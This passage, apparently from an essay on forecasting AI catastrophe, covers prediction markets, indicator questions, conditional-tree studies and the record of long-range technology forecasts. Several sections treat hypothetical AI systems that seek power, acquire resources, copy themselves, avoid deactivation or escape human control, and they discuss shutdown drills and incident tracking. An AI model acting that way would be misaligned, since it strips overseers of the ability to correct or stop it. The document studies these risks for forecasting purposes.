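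Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had already tested a simpler version, a self-resolving market that pays traders according to its own price when it closes at an unannounced time. Over ten rounds, six people estimated the share of black balls in a virtual urn after seeing a few draws. In each round, three traded in an ordinary market, which paid according to the true share, and three in a self-resolving one. The average squared error was 0.033 in the ordinary markets and 0.012 in the self-resolving ones. Almost all of this difference came from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% and the true share was 28%. Without that round, the errors were 0.014 and 0.013. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) also found practically equal accuracy in a larger comparison.

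The traders in the urn experiment had fresh evidence and no obvious reason to manipulate the price, but a company that wanted people to think its AI was safe would have one. *Self resolving prediction markets* estimates that if *M* of *N* traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them sets the final forecast is *M*/*N*, so five manipulators among 50 traders would have a 10% chance. The same critique considers a market on whether AI will destroy humanity. If evidence about the danger builds up gradually, today's traders have a reason to anticipate what better-informed traders will say later. But if AI takes over without further warning, later traders never learn anything new, so the market underestimates the chance of that scenario.

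People can also learn to game such schemes. In an experiment that Lehmann reviews, online workers played a game that rewarded them for matching each other's reports. They soon settled on false reports that paid better than the truth, and a group on fixed pay was more honest. Cheating was easy because players could see the possible earnings and played many rounds. Telling the truth also took no effort, which removed the main advantage of paying people for accuracy. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using these methods in practice.

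### Points and reputation

Metaculus users don't stake money, so they lose no interest by waiting. But their points can also arrive too late to matter, and this can reward them for forecasts they don't believe. A question about whether AGI will arrive before 2100 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. A user who cares only about their score in 2035 therefore does best by forecasting close to 100%, because the question will affect that score only if AGI has arrived by then. On a question about extinction, the same user does best by forecasting close to zero.

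Probably few people calculate like this. Many forecast because they find the question interesting or want to contribute something useful, and others want to impress people who read their reasoning now. But without a usable score, they have less reason to spend an evening on research. The lottery group in Karger and colleagues' experiment shows roughly how much worse forecasts can be as a result, at least among paid strangers answering short-range questions.

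Lehmann notes that proper scoring rules still encourage honesty when there is only some chance that anybody will check the forecast. But that chance must not depend on the answer, and it does for questions about extinction. Platforms can also score users on questions that are relevant to the milestone and resolve sooner, so they get feedback while they are still paying attention.

### What interest rates might reveal

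Investors already trade government bonds that mature decades from now, and the bonds' prices may reflect expectations about AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people would save less and borrow more today if they expected AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. Lenders could then charge more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise.

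In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly

*ρ* + *x* + *γg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *x* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people came to expect 5% growth, it would rise to 6%. It would also rise to 6% if they expected the usual growth and a 3% risk of extinction every year. A high rate therefore couldn't tell anyone whether investors expected abundance or death.

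In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Investors who believe the second explanation can bet that rates will rise, and they profit when other investors change their minds, which could happen well before AI transforms anything. The bet therefore avoids part of the survival problem, but it fails if other investors change their minds too late.

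Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If AI only made today's goods cheaper, people would have less reason to save. But if they expected it to bring treatments for ageing that nobody can buy yet, they might save more to afford them. People who fear extinction might not borrow either, for the same reasons that Caplan's opponents might not. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts higher rates for a different reason. In its model, households compete to own more wealth before transformative AI arrives, which pushes interest rates up long before any breakthrough.

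Government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks also move long-term rates, so AI's effect is hard to isolate. Even if it could be isolated, it would only reflect expectations about growth or death. If people lost control of AI years before either happened, bond prices could stay steady.

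## Asking nearer questions that bear on the milestone

An indicator question resolves sooner than the milestone, and its answer should change the forecast for the milestone. Someone worried about losing control of AI by 2050 might ask whether, before 2030, a developer will have to shut down an AI system that has been acquiring money or computers for itself. The answer would come within a few years, while there might still be time to act on it. But many events that are near and easy to judge have almost no bearing on the milestone, so organisers need a way to measure how much an indicator should change the forecast.

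### Measuring the value of an indicator

Suppose a forecaster gives a bad outcome a 10% chance. They think an indicator event is 30% likely and would raise that chance to 20%. This already commits them to an answer for the case where the event doesn't happen, because the two cases have to average out to 10%:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × *x* = 10%, so *x* ≈ 5.7%.

The forecaster has a 30% chance of moving up by 10 points and a 70% chance of moving down by about 4.3 points. The expected size of the move is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.3, or about 6 points. Upward and downward moves contribute about 3 points each. If they didn't balance, the forecaster would expect to end up above or below the current forecast of 10%, and should change it now.

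People often break this rule without noticing. Suppose a forecaster gives the outcome a 10% chance, the indicator a 60% chance, and the outcome a 20% chance if the indicator happens. This implies a 12% chance that both happen, which is more than the 10% chance they gave the outcome.

Counting points also makes changes in small probabilities look trivial. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% is only a tenth of a point, but it doubles the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses a measure called value of information, which is based on the log score. If *p* is the current probability of the outcome, *c* is the probability of the indicator, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the revised probabilities with and without it, the value of information is

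*c* × *D*(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*q*₀, *p*),

where *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). This is the improvement in log score that the forecaster expects from learning the answer. The institute divides it by the improvement they would expect from an oracle that revealed the outcome itself. In the example, the indicator is worth 0.0216 and the oracle 0.325, so the indicator provides about 7% of what the oracle would.

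The measure doesn't account for timing. An event that reliably happened the day before a point of no return would score very well, but nobody could do much with the warning.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure to find better questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The interviews usually began with events around 2030 and worked towards 2070. Each event became a branching point on the way to extinction, which is why the method is called a conditional tree. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

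The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these judgements, along with rankings by colleagues standing in for experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes per question estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts each did the same for three or six questions. The experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 17% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%.

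The table shows how some of the questions scored, as an average percentage of what an oracle would provide.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
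| Experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Nobody has built an AGI that does well on tests of alignment | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI makes over $1 million of purchases a year on its own | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

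The superforecasters found questions about visible harm most informative, whereas the experts cared more about whether anyone had solved alignment. McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Popular questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models scored close to zero. People presumably answer those questions because they find them interesting, so a question's popularity may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

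These scores are fragile. One superforecaster thought AI had only a 0.5% chance of stopping many people from voting or using their money by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. The question was worth 25% of an oracle for that person and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. The shortlist may also have missed good questions, because one the researchers picked at random from the low scorers came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

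The forecasters' views weren't very stable either. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, which raised the average of those who took part to 0.94%. They may have been reacting to events or to thinking through scenarios.

### Looking for a question that would settle the argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for indicators that would bring opposing camps closer together. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing questions that would resolve by 2030. They then estimated how each answer would change their probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation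 by 2100.

The discussions changed few minds. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

The most promising question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The researchers compared every sceptic with every worried participant and reported on the pair with the median result, whom they called Blake and Yael.

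| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the last row into a 22% chance and calculated that the gap should shrink by about 1.2 points, or 5%. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and seem to have applied the resulting percentage to the gap. Averaging the two possible gaps instead gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

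Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast of the indicator is right. The expected gap is still 22.7 points at Yael's 31.5%, but shrinks by 1.8 points at Blake's 15%. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, because the possible upward and downward moves balance, as they did in the first example. On average, the gap narrows only if evaluators are less likely to find these abilities than Yael thinks. If they do find them, the gap widens, because Yael's forecast moves much further than Blake's.

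Other questions would widen the disagreement between the groups. The worried group's best question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. Most sceptics said this wouldn't affect them at all. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster would come to see at least a 5% risk of extinction. Each group would learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds, though neither question would show why.

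### Were the indicators poor, or is the disagreement about later events?

Some evidence suggests that the indicators were poor. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of them. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value for the median member of either group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another couldn't tell what would count as one.

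The researchers also didn't test combinations of events. In the conditional-trees study, superforecasters said their estimate of the risk would be about 11 times as high if four of the bad events all happened and about 0.3 times as high if none did. Several indicators together might therefore settle more of the argument than the best single indicator.

However, the two groups' longer-term views suggest that they disagree mostly about later events. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years,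 not far below the worried group's 40%. Forecasters can't learn much from events before 2030 about whether capable AI takes a few years or a few centuries to displace people. For the experts in the conditional-trees study, questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 were also far more informative than those resolving by 2030, averaging 5.9% of an oracle's value compared with 0.6%.

A single near-term question can settle most of a strong disagreement. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's full report on the project, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree almost entirely because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. The institute's summary of the project suggests that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to find such a question, because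 if it existed they would already disagree less. The project is fairly good evidence that its participants weren't in Alice and Bob's position.

Choosing a later date doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers included one question about whether economic growth would exceed 15% in a year before 2070. It was very informative for the worried group but almost worthless to the median sceptic, and it was expected to widen the gap by about 5%. Some participants thought such growth would show that powerful AI was controllable, while others saw it as a sign of danger to come. More useful indicators might focus on the step the groups disagree about, from very capable AI to AI that determines what happens. For example, question writers could ask how often governments and companies let AI make major decisions that nobody reviews.

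### Five years after AGI

Conditional questions can separate when a technology arrives from what it does. Metaculus has a series on what the world will be like five years after AGI, including whether an AI company will be a military power and how happy people will be. The most relevant question here is *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), where the forecast was 2% in October 2025, based on 142 forecasters. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both answer the question and find out whether they also disagree about the consequences.

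Readers can also use the series to check whether forecasts are consistent. At the same time, forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100. If AGI is nearly certain to arrive well before then, the two forecasts together imply very little risk from AI after the first five years. Different people answered the two questions and both figures are rounded, so this may mean nothing, but it would be worth asking the forecasters about it.

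A conditional forecast still depends partly on timing. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction within five years of AGI is 5% likely if AGI arrives before 2030 and 1% likely if it arrives later. If they give early arrival a 25% chance, their overall forecast is 2%. If news from the AI companies raises that chance to 50%, their forecast rises to 3%, even though they think early and late arrival are each as dangerous as before. Separate questions for early and late AGI would avoid this. The question is also scheduled to resolve in January 2036, but if general AI arrives on Metaculus' median date as of June 2026, the five years won't end until 2038.

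### Conditional probabilities are not causal effects

Conditional forecasts can mislead people choosing policies. If forecasters think catastrophe is more likely with a new AI law than without one, that doesn't necessarily mean they think the law is harmful. Governments may pass strict laws because AI has become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a forecaster could therefore be more worried after hearing that a law had passed, even if they thought the law itself would help.

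In this invented example, the law reduces the risk whether or not AI turns out to be alarming.

| | Chance of this situation | Chance the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI looks alarming | 20% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| AI looks safe | 80% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The law has a 24% chance of passing overall, and two-thirds of that comes from the alarming situation. The risk given that the law passes is therefore (0.16 × 20% + 0.08 × 1%) / 0.24, or about 14%. The same calculation for the case where the law does not pass gives about 3.5%. A legislator who read these two figures as the effect of the law would conclude that it quadrupled the risk.

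Survival can mislead people in a similar way. One worried participant in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimated probability of catastrophe when assuming 15% growth, because such growth meant that very powerful AI had probably existed for a year without killing everyone, not because they thought growth made people safer.

Organisers can reduce the problem by holding other conditions fixed. For example, they might ask forecasters to estimate the risk with and without the law, assuming in both cases that the same serious incident had already happened. Forecasters could still infer other things from the law's passage, such as that the government is competent, so the difference between the two estimates would be a better but still imperfect measure of the law's effect.

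### Task time horizon

METR's task time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. A model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% success completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The horizon is a convenient indicator because people can track it numerically from one model to the next.

The measure becomes harder to use as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One likely difficulty is that testing a month-long horizon requires month-long tasks and a good estimate of how long people need for them. A question about whether the horizon will pass six months could stay unresolved because nobody has suitable tasks.

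Scores on small tests are noisy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader noted that it had solved five of the 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points.

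A longer horizon is also only indirect evidence about a point of no return. It measures what AI can do, but people's ability to stop AI depends on much more than that. It is probably most useful for updating forecasts of automated AI research.

### Loss-of-control incidents and shutdown

Incidents are closer to what people fear. In the conditional-trees study, the question about developers shutting down a power-seeking AI was one of the few that were among the more informative for both superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters gave such a shutdown a 38% chance of happening by 2050, and the experts gave it 54%.

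But a count of incidents can mislead. If companies run three times as many AI agents and incidents double, the rate per agent has fallen by a third. The count also rises when companies report incidents more honestly. People also imagine events of different severity when they read the same words. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a worried forecaster may picture an AI resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures something harmless that only technically meets the criteria. Question writers can narrow this difference by requiring a minimum level of damage and an outside investigation, such as METR's investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

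Shutdown drills would provide more direct evidence, but forecasters may disagree about what a failure means. Some of the worried participants said they would be less worried if METR found that AI could avoid deactivation, because testers would have caught the problem in time. Others would be more worried, because dangerous AI would have come sooner than they expected. A follow-up question could separate these views by asking whether a second drill, six months after the first failure, would succeed.

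### Automated AI research and company declarations

AI companies hold most of the evidence about automated AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows what an evaluator can learn from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. They estimated that scores on an index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

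This estimate is a much better indicator than a company's press release, but it would still be awkward to resolve a question with. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4 instead of 1.9. A question about whether progress had become at least 1.5 times as fast would resolve differently depending on whose models counted. Outsiders also can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

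Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate still persuaded many people to expect faster progress. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets that threshold if it either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. In its amended securities filing, Anthropic said it relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

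If a platform had asked when Anthropic would declare that it had met this threshold, the question would have resolved on 10 November 2026, with a clear source. But the declaration was partly a forecast, so the resolution would not have proved that current models had reached the threshold.

The difference affects how far other forecasts should move. The forecaster in the earlier example gives a bad outcome a 10% chance, and would say 20% after seeing the indicator and 5.7% after learning it wouldn't happen. Suppose the indicator is now a research speed-up that a company says it expects, and the forecaster thinks the company has a 60% chance of being right. Their new estimate should be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5.7%, or about 14%, rather than the 20% they would give if they had observed the speed-up.

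A company can also be late to declare that it has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) also found that an earlier risk report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. Companies have mixed incentives, because a declaration may bring new obligations but also advertises how capable their AI is, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

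Question writers can still use company declarations if they separate the possible grounds for making one. One question could be about when the company says it has met the threshold, for any reason, and another about when it reports that it has observed the speed-up in its own research. A third could be about when an outside evaluator with access to internal data publishes an estimate above a stated figure, using a named index and a fixed set of developers. In November 2026, the first question would have resolved yes while the second stayed open, and forecasters could have seen that the company was predicting a speed-up it had not yet reported observing.

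## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

Indicator questions can improve a forecast for a milestone, but someone choosing a career or drafting a law still has to decide how far to trust forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. They can check how accurate older forecasts were, because many technology predictions published since the 1960s were for dates that have now passed.

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the record of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much its staff should rely on such forecasts when making grants. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much from the record. He found only a few studies that had scored large collections of forecasts, all with serious limitations. He thought scoring more collections himself would take more work than the results would be worth.

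### Why the record is hard to read

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Another forecast from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

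Other forecasts were clear. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so a scorer still has to choose between calling the forecast wrong and calling it accurate to within 3%.

Scorers can also lack the data to check a clear forecast. In 1967 a forecaster predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources whose figures differed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasts about AI could become similarly hard to check if a company retires a benchmark or a statistical agency changes how it counts jobs.

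Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, which makes it hard to judge their calibration. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they had been 50% sure of each one, but badly overconfident if they had been 90% sure. Words like "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different probabilities.

A hit rate also means little without a baseline, because anyone can score well by predicting only things that are almost certain. A fair test would compare the forecasts with a simple method applied to the same statements, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight line through past data. Organisers rarely made this comparison, and it is too late to run such a poll for forecasts made in 1967.

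Finally, the forecasters often had little reason to try hard. Many exercises had no concrete plan to check the answers, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most high-profile studies ever checked the forecasts. People on Metaculus or the LEAP panel know that someone will score at least their nearer forecasts, which is one reason to hope that modern forecasters will do better.

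Open Philanthropy tried to improve matters by paying the team that produced Fye et al. (2013), a study with an unusually transparent method, to do a new study focused on long-range forecasts. The team treated every forecast as a prediction of the year something would first happen. This let them count near misses, but it also produced odd verdicts in many cases, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

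### Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. The book drew on five years of work at Kahn's research institute and listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

Richard Albright scored the list in 2002. He asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to rate each prediction independently on a five-point scale, where 1 was a remarkable success, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", and 4 and 5 were failures. About 45% of the predictions had an average rating of 2 or lower, which he counted as accurate. The successes included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst failures included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

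Whether 45% is a poor result depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They said they would endorse roughly nine in ten of the predictions or slightly more, which could mean several things. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, found a clue in their separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so if they thought everything on the main list was more likely than that, they must have given each item more than an 83% chance.

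On that reading they were hugely overconfident. Someone who gave all 100 innovations a 90% chance and saw 45 of them happen would have a Brier score of

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45.

They would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is more forgiving in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He argues that overconfidence and lack of foresight are separate faults, so people whose bold predictions come true nearly half the time may know something useful, even if they claimed to be almost certain. His argument is fair, but it depends on how bold the predictions were in 1967, and no one recorded what other experts thought then. Albright's judges also differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had happened.

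### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky had a stake in this question because he had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history, and a common reply was that people are very bad at predicting the distant future. To test that, he commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because he vaguely remembered them being called the "Big Three", so he wasn't selecting for accuracy.

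Arb searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction and ignored their stories. Its scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on). The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult | Difficult, technology only, with a definite date |
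|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) | 83% (5 of 6) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) | 55% (6 of 11) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) | 0% (0 of 1) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

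Asimov's five out of six in the strictest category is the best-looking result in the table, but it is also one of the weakest. Someone with a 50% chance of getting each prediction right would do at least that well 11% of the time. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average range of the same writer's dated predictions. The scorers also judged difficulty after they knew what had happened, which makes it hard to tell what would have seemed surprising in 1964.

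Hit rates also depend on how ambiguous predictions are scored. Asimov's overall rate of 44% falls to 35% if his 14 ambiguous predictions all count as wrong, and rises to 56% if they all count as right. For technology alone the range is wider, from 48% to 83%.

Karnofsky expects today's forecasts about transformative AI to be more reliable because people have put far more work into them, including surveys of hundreds of researchers and reports that took thousands of hours. Science fiction writers like Asimov and Clarke were mostly guessing off the cuff. But Kahn and Wiener had the support of an institute, and they were right about as often as Asimov and Clarke. This is only weak evidence that effort doesn't help, because the two groups made different predictions and different people judged them.

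### How scoring changes the verdict

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil and his admirers say that 86% of his predictions were correct, a figure that counts those that came true a year or two late. An article repeating that figure linked to a Wikipedia list of his predictions, and a critic who scored that list strictly as written found that 7% were correct. Similar scoring of two other well-known futurists, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, gave 3% and 10%.

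Other assessments of Kurzweil's predictions give results in between. Karnofsky cites two that cover predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. For 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, 52% were flatly false, and the false and weakly false predictions outnumbered the others by almost three to one. Because Kurzweil made both sets in the same year, this is some evidence that forecasts are less accurate at twenty years than at ten, though his predictions for 2019 may also have been bolder.

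Strict scoring can be unfair to people who give details, since one wrong detail can get an otherwise good prediction marked wrong, while lenient scoring rewards vagueness. Which approach is better depends on what the forecast is for. Someone choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one needs the date, so a prediction that came true 15 years late was wrong for their purposes. A historian asking whether anybody saw smartphones coming can score more leniently.

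Some of Kurzweil's errors came from extending trends he had exaggerated. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. The actual rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from reductions in early deaths, which can't continue indefinitely. A trend line is therefore a reasonable baseline only if the starting figures are right and the trend's causes are likely to last.

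Muehlhauser's review also cites a 2018 study of military technology forecasts by Kott and Perconti. Karnofsky gives overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% for two papers from the review. The first appears to be Kott and Perconti's and the second Fye and colleagues'. He warns that the rates are hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the predictions were. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser didn't find the model convincing. The two rates don't show that military technology is twice as predictable as other kinds.

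### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best long-range study used probabilities, clear questions and a proper scoring rule, but it was about politics. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, along with 40 about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

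The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline is a forecast that always gives the true frequency of change for that period. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

| Topic | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
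| | Baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secession | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with range but was still better than the baseline after 25 years. The specialists had given an average probability of 72% to countries that did declare nuclear weapons within that time and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters. Specialists on borders did no better than anyone else. In 2015 Tetlock had written that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and occasional lucky hits. These results are some evidence that people can make such predictions.

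Tetlock and colleagues describe their questions as easy ones in a calm period of history. They chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. Low scores are also easier to get when most events don't happen. About 65% of all the answers were zero, and answering zero for every country would have scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons at 25 years.

Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The study counts five such events at 25 years because both the 1988 and the 1997 questions included Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan tested just after India in 1998, so the two events were hardly independent. The specialists deserve credit for picking out the right countries, but their advantage is based on very few events.

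The same people also forecast nuclear war, which is closer to an irreversible milestone. The nuclear specialists gave it an average chance of 5% within ten years, compared with 13% for the others. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists have the better Brier score for the period to 2022, at 0.01 against 0.06. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. No one can tell from a single run of history whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or were lucky. Similarly, people who think a loss of control over AI is unlikely will have the better score every year until it happens, whether or not they have judged the risk correctly.

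Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too slowly as the forecast period grew longer. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave at least 10% for five years gave lower estimates for the longer periods than this formula implies. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people had trouble moving away from their first answer, though the lower estimates would be reasonable if they expected the risk to decline.

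These findings apply only partly to technology. Specialists on nuclear weapons had decades of cases to learn from and could look for well-known signs, such as an active weapons programme or a serious threat from a neighbour, but there is no past case of people losing control of AI. The researchers could also list the plausible nuclear powers in advance, whereas no one in 1997 could have listed the AI systems of 2022. AI can also change more in a year than most borders do in a generation. The study makes it harder to argue that all forecasts beyond ten years are worthless, but its results for border specialists are a reason not to assume that knowing a subject is enough to forecast it well.

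### Does accuracy fall with range?

Forecasting websites have far more data, though most of it comes from short-range forecasts. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed about 47,500 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record forecasts and anyone can judge the outcome. The longer-range forecasts scored better.

| Time until resolution | Predictions | Mean Brier score |
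|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

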